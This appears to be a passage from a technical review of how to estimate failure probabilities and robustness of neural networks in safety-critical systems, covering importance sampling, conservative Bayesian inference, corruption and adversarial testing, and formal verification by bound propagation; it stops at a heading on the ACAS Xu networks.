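Most representative tests are uneventful, so specialists spend nearly all their time labelling cases that the network gets right. The evaluator can instead test likely failures more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a demand $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in use and $Q(x)$ in the test, a failure on it counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ failures:

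$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 if it did not. The estimate is right on average as long as every demand that could make the system fail has some chance of being selected. Zhao notes that a single test campaign can then be used for both debugging and acceptance.

In the earlier invented table of encounters, unlit roads accounted for 5% of encounters and 80% of failures. The most efficient test of that detector would put 36% of its cases on unlit roads, 24% on lit streets and 40% in daylight. Each failure on an unlit road would count as 0.14 of a failure, and each failure in daylight as two. This test would need about a third as many cases as a representative one for the same precision. The saving is limited because daylight encounters are so common that even a tiny failure rate there matters, so the test still needs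 many daylight cases.

That calculation used the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to find. In practice, the evaluator needs some other clue to where the failures are. DeepEST, which Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, uses either the network's confidence in its answer or a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. It picks the first test input at random. After that, four times in five on average, it uses the clue and the inputs already chosen to favour suspicious inputs. The rest of the time it picks at random. In their experiments, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

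A larger comparison, *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), was less favourable. It ran eight sampling methods on 11 networks, with 200 labelled cases per run in the main comparison. On handwritten digits, random sampling exposed about 15 errors on average, whereas confidence-guided DeepEST exposed about 80. But most of the methods estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling, and DeepEST did worse. Another method, which first picked a group of inputs and then an input within it, sometimes produced estimates that were far off. This happened when the network was confident and wrong, because the method rarely selects such inputs and so gives each one a very large weight. Safety evaluators should worry most about these errors, because a runtime monitor that relies on confidence will miss them.

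All nine classifiers in that comparison failed on at least 5% of inputs. If a model failed on only 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 200 would usually contain no failures, so the results are weak evidence of how much reweighting helps at the failure rates that safety requires. The choice of clue also matters. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models that classify code, and only some of the findings from image networks held. Measures of the model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representation of the input gave more dependable accuracy estimates, though both varied a lot between tasks.

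Several papers from 2026 deal with rarer failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models in rounds, each time sampling more of the kinds of questions the model failed in the previous round. It also includes some cases from the original distribution, which limits the weight of each failure in the estimate. If a tenth of all cases come from that distribution, no failure can have a weight above ten.

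The zero-failure formula does not apply to reweighted results, because each test contributes a weight instead of a 0 or 1. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a bound that does apply, and it tightens as the sampling concentrates on the true failure regions. A safety claim needs a bound like this because the estimate alone could be far too low by chance.

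No weighting can correct for failures that never appeared in the sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses this by altering a language model to fail more often and computing two estimates from one batch of its outputs. In one illustration, 1,024 outputs contained 124 failures. One estimate reweights the outputs, and the other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as the alteration is removed. Because the two estimates depend on different assumptions, a large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

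### Starting from prior confidence

The other way to need fewer tests is to use what the evaluator already knows. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the failure probability. Evaluators can rarely justify that much detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified details can determine the estimate.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, the evaluator commits to two statements about the unknown failure probability $X$:

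$$\Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1$$

The first expresses a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The second sets a floor $p_l$, below which the failure probability cannot go because, for instance, a tyre or a computer chip can always fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The theorem finds the one that gives the least confidence in the required limit $p$ after $n$ demands with $k$ failures. Write $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$ for the probability of the observed sequence of results if the failure probability is $x$. For any $p$ above $\varepsilon$, the least confidence is then

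$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\,L(x_2)}$$

The worst prior puts all its probability on two values of the failure probability. The first, $x_1$, represents a good system and is the value between $p_l$ and $\varepsilon$ that makes the observed results least likely. The second, $x_2$, represents a bad system and is the value at or above $p$ that makes them most likely. When there are no failures, $x_1$ equals $\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ equals $p$.

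Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that the pedestrian detector fails less than once in 10,000 conflicts, and wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. With no failures, the condition is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9999^n}{0.9 \times 0.9999^n + 0.1 \times 0.999^n} \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n} \ge \frac{19}{9}$$

which gives $n = 830$, little more than a quarter of 2,995. The good detector in this calculation has a 92% chance of getting through 830 conflicts and the bad one a 44% chance. Such a weak test is enough only because the evaluator was nearly convinced beforehand.

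| Confidence before testing that the detector fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | Failure-free conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An evaluator with 50% confidence needs more tests than the classical rule requires. The same happens with cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an evaluator who is 90% confident that self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars match the human fatality rate, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. These two statements can never support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test.

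If the floor in the detector example is one failure in a million, a single failure raises the total from 830 conflicts to about 7,660, compared with 4,740 under the classical rule. The worst prior now allows for the possibility that a good detector would almost never fail, so the observed failure is strong evidence that this detector is bad.

The conclusion therefore depends on justifying the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on the verification of simple backup systems, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence proved as good as claimed. Taken literally, the last would require a record in which about nine of every ten comparable detectors failed less than once in 10,000 conflicts. Few makers are likely to have such a record. Strong prior confidence is easier to justify for an emergency brake with a few hundred lines of ordinary code than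 for the network it backs up. Any test used to establish the prior cannot also count as one of the 830.

An evaluator who cannot settle on one value of $\theta$ can report the result for a range of values. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for language models by using a set of priors in the calculation and reporting the range of results.

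### Independent tests and a fixed model

All these formulas assume that the result of one test does not affect the probability of failure in the next. Three thousand encounters recorded on 150 drives may break this assumption, because the weather, the road and the state of the lens change little during a drive. In the extreme case, all the encounters on a drive succeed or fail together, and the evaluator effectively has 150 tests, which support a limit of only about 1 in 50. Taking one encounter from each of many drives is slower but avoids the problem.

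*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the case where an evaluator is unsure whether tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. This is because a very long run without failures may mean either that the system is good or that it has only been tested in easy conditions, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the data alone. The fall comes much later when the evaluator has little doubt about independence.

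The formulas also assume that the network stays the same. Developers often retrain a network that fails a test and then test it again. If every version is exactly at the limit and faces a fresh zero-failure test, each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

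Some evidence can carry over from one version of a system to the next. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven the 69 million miles needed under the strong prior, and the maker then updates it. The updated car needs another 19 million miles without a death if the maker is 99% confident that the update made it no worse, and 170 million if the maker is 80% confident. The 170 million exceeds the original 69 million because the evaluator has no direct prior confidence in the new version and has to rely on the comparison with the old one.

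Zhao and colleagues advise against deciding whether a car is safe by extrapolating from a failure rate that has fallen over many updates. An improving trend does not guarantee that each update was an improvement. If the latest one made things worse, the forecast would not show it until the next failure.

### Popov's objection to the black box

The hardest assumption to check is that the tests match the operational profile. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), Peter Popov argues that the usual calculations for autonomous cars hide this assumption by adding up miles regardless of where the car drove them. He calls this a black-box model because it gives the car a single accident probability for all miles. A manufacturer could then gather most of its evidence on quiet motorways and use it to make a claim about city streets.

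Popov addresses this by dividing the operational design domain into operating conditions, each with its own accident probability and prior. The share of driving in each condition is also uncertain, and the evaluator updates the estimate as miles accumulate. The overall accident probability is the sum of the conditions' accident probabilities, weighted by their shares of driving, as in the earlier table of encounters.

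The main example uses five driving conditions and invented numbers. A small fleet drives 500 miles without an accident. The evaluator had expected 10% of driving to be in the most dangerous condition, but 127 of the 500 miles are. The table shows the confidence that the accident probability per mile is below 3 in 1,000.

| Stage | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 82% |
| After, with conservative Bayesian inference | 93% |
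| After, with an ordinary black-box model | 91% |
| After, with separate operating conditions | 76% |

Accident-free driving raised the accident probability estimated by Popov's model, because the expected share of the most dangerous condition rose from 10% to about 23%, which outweighed the slightly lower accident probability within each condition. The supposedly conservative method gave the lowest estimate.

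How much this matters depends on why the cars drove where they did. If the 500 miles were a fair sample of future use, the evaluator has learned that the cars will face more danger than expected, and should be more worried. If test engineers chose the routes, the evaluator learns nothing about future use from those miles. Keeping the original shares and updating only the accident probabilities then lowers the expected accident probability from about 0.0023 to 0.0020 per mile, whereas Popov's calculation raises it to about 0.0025. His example is therefore weaker evidence against the black-box approach when the profile comes from a separate source, though the objection to adding up miles driven in different conditions still applies.

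Popov also finds the conservative method too harsh once accidents occur. With two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence in a limit of 2 in 1,000 drops from 41% to about 0.003%, while his own model still gives 34%.

Salako and Muhammad reply that conservative Bayesian inference gives the worst case only for the evidence and the model that the evaluator puts in, and that it would have stayed conservative in Popov's example if it had included the operating conditions. This concedes much of Popov's point, and their own results also show that leaving out detail can make a cautious calculation optimistic. They study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. After a failure, an evaluator whose records do not distinguish the two regains confidence with a moderate amount of further testing. With records that do distinguish them, the same evaluator may need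 a thousand times as much testing, or may never regain confidence, depending on the prior.

Adding detail also has drawbacks. Strigini (2021) regards predictions built from a system's parts as useful for design but less trustworthy for complex systems, because they require accurate knowledge of too many things. Popov's model requires a prior for every condition and assumes that results in one condition give no information about the others. He acknowledges that this assumption may be hard to justify, since a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The black-box model makes the opposite assumption, that a mile driven in any condition is equally informative about all of them. The actual relationship between conditions is probably somewhere between these two extremes.

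For the pedestrian detector, a reasonable compromise is to use a few conditions that clearly differ in risk, such as daylight, lit streets and unlit roads, and to record the condition of every test. If the car later goes on sale in a region with darker roads, the maker can reweight the old results and run new tests only for conditions with too little evidence. Requiring the limit of 1 in 1,000 to hold separately in each condition would take 2,995 failure-free conflicts per condition, or nearly 9,000 in all.

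## Measuring robustness to altered inputs

A representative test contains only the images that someone recorded. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one of them might miss the same pedestrian if the camera were slightly out of focus or the light a little dimmer. To measure robustness to such changes, evaluators alter test inputs whose correct answers are already known, so one labelled image can supply thousands of tests.

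According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), a draft international standard from 2022 defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, so a measurable claim must specify which alterations it covers, how large they may be, and whether they are accidental or deliberate.

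### Three questions and their metrics

The usual metric for how much accuracy a network loses in fog, blur or sensor noise is the corruption error, the share of wrong answers on corrupted copies of the test images, averaged over several severities. Some benchmarks divide it by the error of a fixed older network. Corruption error suits conditions that developers expect and can imitate.

*Can any small alteration make the network wrong?* Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of $N$ test images that the network gets right under every permitted alteration:

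$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\gamma\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for image $x_i$, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\gamma$ is the limit on its size, often a cap on the change to each pixel. The image counts as a failure if even one allowed alteration among trillions makes the model answer wrongly. This is the right metric for security because an attacker will look for such an alteration.

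*What fraction of plausible alterations makes the network wrong?* Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the answer stays right when the alteration is random:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right]$$

The evaluator has to state the distribution of $\delta$. This metric suits the reactor controller, since makers of temperature sensors usually publish how noisy their sensors are.

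A network can score well on one robustness metric and zero on another. In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified 94.85% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For images that the network had classified correctly, 97.64% of random alterations left the answer right. Its worst-case robust accuracy was still 0%, because a search found an alteration within this limit that caused an error for every image.

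### Testing in artificial fog and darkness

For a corruption test, the evaluator writes a program that imitates each condition, sets a few levels of severity, applies them to the test images and runs the network on the altered images. The test requires no access to the network's weights. The practice began with ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, and Michaelis and colleagues later extended it to object detection in driving scenes.

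In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors for finding missing people in drone images. They applied nine corruptions, each at three severities, to two sets of images and measured the relative loss of recall (the share of people a detector finds). They set each detector's score threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team cannot retune the detector every time the weather changes.

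On one image set, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11%. Darkening the images to the level of dim dusk, about 4.5% of the original light, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both sets. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. An operator would have no warning, because the detectors' output is the same for a frame full of undetected people as for an empty one.

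*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a study of 61 object detectors and 76 models that label every pixel of an image, concludes that artificial corruptions can stand in for real changes in conditions. The drone results only partly support this. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors on milder artificial darkness, recall at the harshest artificial level rose by 0.06 to 0.19, but the gain did not carry over to real night images. The artificial test revealed a real weakness, but relying on it alone would have wrongly suggested that the training had corrected it.

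Severity grades also need careful interpretation. At the highest grade, artificial smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of people in one and 6% in the other. Motion blur was scaled to the size of the frame, so it was 100 pixels long in one image set and 16 in the other, even though most people in both sets were roughly the same size in pixels. Some of the difference in results between the two sets may therefore come from the test design.

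*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four recent detectors all still lost precision steadily as corruption became more severe. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also found that accuracy on ordinary images had improved faster over the years than robustness. In the simulated driving scenes of *Safety2Drive* (2025), snow seriously impaired a camera-based detector in every scenario, while bad weather had less effect on one that used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This result gives some support for equipping cars with a second kind of sensor.

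None of these scores is a failure probability. An average over severities gives thick fog the same weight as thin mist, however often each occurs on the road. To correct this, the evaluator has to know how often each severity occurs, but severity is hard to judge from recorded images. In *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 kinds of corruption, the correlation between a baseline model's scores and severity was 0.77 for underexposure but −0.16 for sensor noise.

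### Searching for the worst alteration

There are far too many possible alterations to try them all, so evaluators use the network's own calculations to guide the search. The standard method, projected gradient descent, works like training in reverse. It holds the weights fixed and changes the image to make the loss larger:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the permitted range.
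2. Calculate for every pixel whether a small increase in brightness would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Trim any change that exceeds the limit $\gamma$.
5. Repeat, often 10 or 20 times, and check whether the answer is now wrong.

The evaluator needs the weights, or at least a way to compute these directions. Any failure the search finds is real, but an unsuccessful search does not show that none exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. Only a mathematical proof can provide a lower limit.

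Zhang and colleagues compared the standard network with two others. One was trained on random alterations, with most emphasis on those that produced the largest losses. The other underwent adversarial training, in which each training step uses alterations found by a worst-case search. The table shows the measured robust accuracy.

| Training | 10-step search | 20-step search | 20-step search with a different loss |
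|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Random alterations, emphasis on the worst | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% |

With only the 10-step search, the middle network would have seemed nearly as robust as the adversarially trained one. A likely explanation is that the middle network's loss barely changes around many images, or changes erratically, so the search gets poor directions even though slightly different images would be misclassified. A loss that compares the network's scores differently can restore useful directions.

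Robust accuracy should level off as the number of search steps grows, without collapsing when the evaluator changes the loss or the starting point. The search is broken if random noise causes failures it missed, or if accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the alteration, since the search could then replace the image with a picture of something else. A cautious evaluator runs several different searches and counts an image as robust only if it survives them all. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy a little further, to 46.34%.

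*SemSegBench & DetecBench* used 20 steps on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. The middle row suggests that even a comparison can be wrong at 20 steps if one of the models sends the search in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the fraction of alterations that fail

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how often a network fails under random alterations instead of checking only whether it can fail. The simple way is to draw alterations at random, run the network on each and count the failures, but this takes many runs when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within about 10% takes roughly $10^{r+2}$ samples, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For a one-in-a-million chance of failure, that means 100 million runs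 for each image.

Webb and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The method requires a measure of how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, they use $s$, the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right answer. It is negative while the network is right and reaches zero when the network fails.

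1. Draw a few thousand random alterations and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them, say the top 10%, reach or exceed.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the set is back to full size.
4. Shift each copy by many small random moves, rejecting any that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
5. Set a new, higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.
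6. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

Fixed-level splitting, an older variant, requires the evaluator to choose the levels beforehand (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, 2026). Setting the levels adaptively removes the need to guess them.

If 10% of the alterations survive each of five rounds and 40% of the final set are failures, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.4$, or 4 in a million. With 5,000 alterations and 100 moves per copy in each round, splitting takes about 2.5 million runs. Plain sampling would need about 25 million for similar precision if the moves make the copies fully independent, and fewer if they don't. If failures were ten times rarer, splitting would need about one more round, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs.

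If the network never fails within the permitted range, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and treat the probability as zero, which is weaker than a proof. The method also depends on $s$ rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If failures occupy a small region and $s$ does not rise around it, the copies may never reach it. Unlike a gradient-guided search, splitting needs only the network's scores, not its weights.

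The choice of noise usually matters more than the choice of sampling method. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures. Most assume random noise in the pixels, and only two deal with changes such as rotation. Rain on a lens blurs whole patches of an image, so a result for independent pixel noise is weak evidence of how a model will perform in rain.

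High probabilistic robustness doesn't always mean fewer failures. Zhang and colleagues calculate it only for images that the network gets right before any alteration. Multiplying it by the accuracy on unaltered images gives roughly the share of all cases that the network gets right, which is closer to what a safety evaluator wants.

| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
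|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tested 229 models and say that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They also report that it lowers ordinary accuracy, and in this example that loss outweighs the gain in robustness when the noise is small. At a noise level of 0.03, the adversarially trained network makes more than twice as many errors as the standard one, but at 0.12 it makes far fewer. Which network is more reliable therefore depends on how much noise the camera will produce in use.

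### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built a model that combines robustness with the operational profile, and Dong and colleagues extended it. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the probability that an input in each cell makes the network fail, weight it by the probability that a demand falls in that cell, and add up the results:

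$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the failure probability in cell $i$, $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the cell's weight and $\lambda$ is the probability of a wrong answer on the next input. The sum has the same form as the earlier table of pedestrian encounters, but the evaluator estimates each $\lambda_i$ by altering inputs within the cell instead of waiting for enough recorded examples. An example with three very large cells and invented figures shows the arithmetic.

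| Cell | Weight | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Fog | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00100 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00132 |

Fog is the rarest condition but accounts for three quarters of the failures. If these were conflicts with pedestrians, the detector would exceed its limit of 1 in 1,000. Halving the failure probability in fog would reduce the total to 0.00082, whereas removing every failure in clear weather would only reduce it to 0.00125. The total is just as sensitive to the weight given to fog, which must be estimated from weather records.

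Real cells are much smaller, because every input in a cell must have the same right answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues measure the distance between examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that distance. A cell that contains labelled examples takes their label. If the labels conflict, the researchers cautiously assume that the network always fails in that cell. Empty cells take the network's majority answer, as described earlier. The researchers also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.

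Their simplest demonstration classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The model gives a failure probability of 0.49%, but the network's error on test points is 1.8%. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, and the model's is too low by a factor of almost four. The empty cells may be the reason, since the network's output there is in effect checked against its own predictions. The published upper bound, also 0.49% after rounding, fits their formula only if the figure they call a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

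Images make the problem worse, because splitting the range of every number in a 256-by-256 colour image in two would produce at least 10^59,000 cells. In 2021, the researchers compressed the images and examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for a set of handwritten digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds each, the CIFAR-10 cells would take about 43 hours to examine. Dong and colleagues instead randomly sampled small regions around images they had compressed and then reconstructed.

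The two versions give very different failure probabilities for the handwritten digits: 3.7% for the 2021 version and 0.047% for the later one, although the networks tested had the same training error and the same test error of 2.35%. The later figure may be low partly because reconstructed images lack some of the untidy detail of real ones and are easier to classify. Whatever the reason, a 77-fold difference means that the result depends more on the approximations than on the network. An evaluator could use the method to find which regions contribute most to the total, but the total is not yet reliable enough to show that a system meets its target.

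### The underwater vehicle and the ground vehicle

Dong and colleagues applied the later version to two robots. For each robot, they compared a normally trained object detector with an adversarially trained one. They reported the estimated failure probability as a curve, along with the mean average precision, a score that penalises missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

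The underwater vehicle had to recognise six kinds of object, such as pipes and gas canisters, in a simulated tank. Adversarial training lowered the detector's precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. But the estimated failure probability also fell, because the detector's predictions became much more stable under noise of up to 0.06 per pixel.

The ground vehicle was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and its precision on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable, despite the gain in robustness. This fits the pattern in the CIFAR-10 results. They did not check the estimates in either study against failures counted over later missions, so the curves are better evidence of which detector is more reliable than of how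 reliable either one is.

### Whether the worst case matters when nobody is attacking

Webb and colleagues argue that a perfectly robust network is probably unattainable for a task like recognising objects in front of a car, and that some risk is acceptable in most applications. On this view, the maker needs to know whether failures are rare enough. Zhao likewise treats worst-case measures as suited to security and probabilistic ones as suited to safety.

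Worst-case and random-noise measures of robustness can give very different results, as one of Dong and colleagues' tests shows. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel to a single handwritten digit and used splitting to estimate that about $6 \times 10^{-19}$ of these alterations cause a failure. A proof tool could not verify that the region was free of failures, and a worst-case search found a failure just outside it, at 0.315. A worst-case evaluation would have to report that the digit might be unsafe, although random noise would practically never cause the failure.

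*SemSegBench & DetecBench* takes the opposite position and measures reliability by performance under attack, because this approximates the worst case. In its own results, however, almost all the models that label pixels failed completely under a common limit on the change per pixel, so the measure could hardly distinguish between them. When the size of the change was defined differently, robustness to attack was only loosely related to robustness to natural corruption, so a good result on one cannot replace a test of the other.

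A better argument for measuring the worst case is that the assumed noise distribution may be wrong. The figure of $6 \times 10^{-19}$ holds for evenly distributed, independent pixel noise. A faulty sensor or a striped coat might produce the kind of pattern that such noise almost never produces. Feedback can cause a similar problem in the reactor. A wrong valve setting can keep the process in the region where the controller is wrong, and independent random draws would understate how long it stays there.

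These are reasons to use worst-case search as debug testing and to check whether anything in the real system could cause each failure it finds. Like other debug tests, the search does not give a failure probability. The pedestrian detector also needs worst-case figures for a separate security analysis, since anyone wearing a printed pattern can walk in front of a car.

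## Proving properties of a network mathematically

A harmful alteration may exist even if a search doesn't find one. Formal verification can rule this out by proving mathematically that no input in a stated region makes the network give a forbidden output. The evaluator needs the network's full structure and all its weights. The result for each region is "true", "false" or "unknown", not a failure probability.

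Engineers already use such proofs for conventional software. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for systems at the higher safety integrity levels, and that the standard did not then recommend AI techniques for them.

### Queries, soundness and completeness

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs and a property $\psi$ of the output. The verifier, a program that answers such queries, tries to establish that

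$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

that is, for every input in the region, the output satisfies the property. For the retinal network, the region might be every version of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and the property might be that the score stays above the referral threshold. For the reactor controller, the region might be a range of temperatures and pressures, and the property that the coolant valve is at least half open.

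A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes returns "unknown" for a property that is true. Safety depends mainly on soundness, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while a sound but incomplete one can only fail to approve a safe network.

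### A small proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1-h_2$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The region is $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.5, and the property is that $y$ is at least 0.58.

The method that takes the least computation passes intervals through the network. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs only when $x_1 = 0.4$, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs only when $x_1 = 0.6$. No single input gives both.

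A linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by keeping the bounds as expressions in $x_1$ and $x_2$. Since $x_1+x_2$ is always positive here, $h_1$ equals it exactly. For $h_2$, the method replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range from −0.1 to 0.3:

$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2)+0.075$$

Substituting this into the output gives

$$y \ge (x_1+x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1-x_2) - 0.075 = 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.075$$

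The right side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it is 0.55. That is closer but still not enough.

The remaining error comes from the straight line, which is needed only because $x_1-x_2$ can have either sign. So split the region by that sign:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1-x_2$ and $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.60.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.70.

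Every input falls into one of the two cases, so $y$ is at least 0.60 and the property holds. The interval method could not have proved this even with splitting. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$ it would still give 0.40, because it does not account for $x_1$ cancelling out.

If the property had been that $y$ is at least 0.61, the same calculation would have led to a counterexample, since $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ give $y = 0.60$.

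### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Carrying intervals or linear expressions through the layers is called bound propagation. Splitting the problem into cases, bounding each one and splitting again where the bound is too weak is called branch and bound. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the two. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how it works:

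1. Work backwards from the output to the inputs to obtain linear bounds, as in the relaxation above.
2. Adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. These slopes are the α in the name.
3. If the bounds are still too weak, choose a neuron whose input can have either sign and split on that sign.
4. Bound both cases, using the sign as an extra condition. The multipliers that bring in this condition are the β.
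5. Drop every case that is now proved and keep splitting the rest, until none is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

To bound $y$ from above in the small network, the verifier uses a line below the ReLU function. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 works. Raising the slope from 0 to 1 tightens the bound from $y \le 1.1$ to $y \le 1.0$, which is the true maximum. The verifier finds good slopes by gradient steps, much as training finds good weights.

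The β multipliers improve the lower bound on $y$ in the case $x_1 < x_2$. Without them, the bound is 0.70, which comes from a corner outside that case, $x_1 = 0.4$, $x_2 = 0.3$. Since $x_1-x_2$ is negative throughout the case, adding a positive multiple of it to $y$ makes the result smaller, so $y \ge x_1+x_2+\beta(x_1-x_2)$. With β = 1, the right side is $2x_1$, and the bound rises to 0.80.

Each neuron whose sign is undetermined can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about $10^{15}$ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, good bounds settle many cases early, and a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once.

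Memory is another limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They tested two ways of splitting the work between two processors. Dividing the calculation almost halved peak memory but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds identical and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

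### The ACAS Xu aircraft networks

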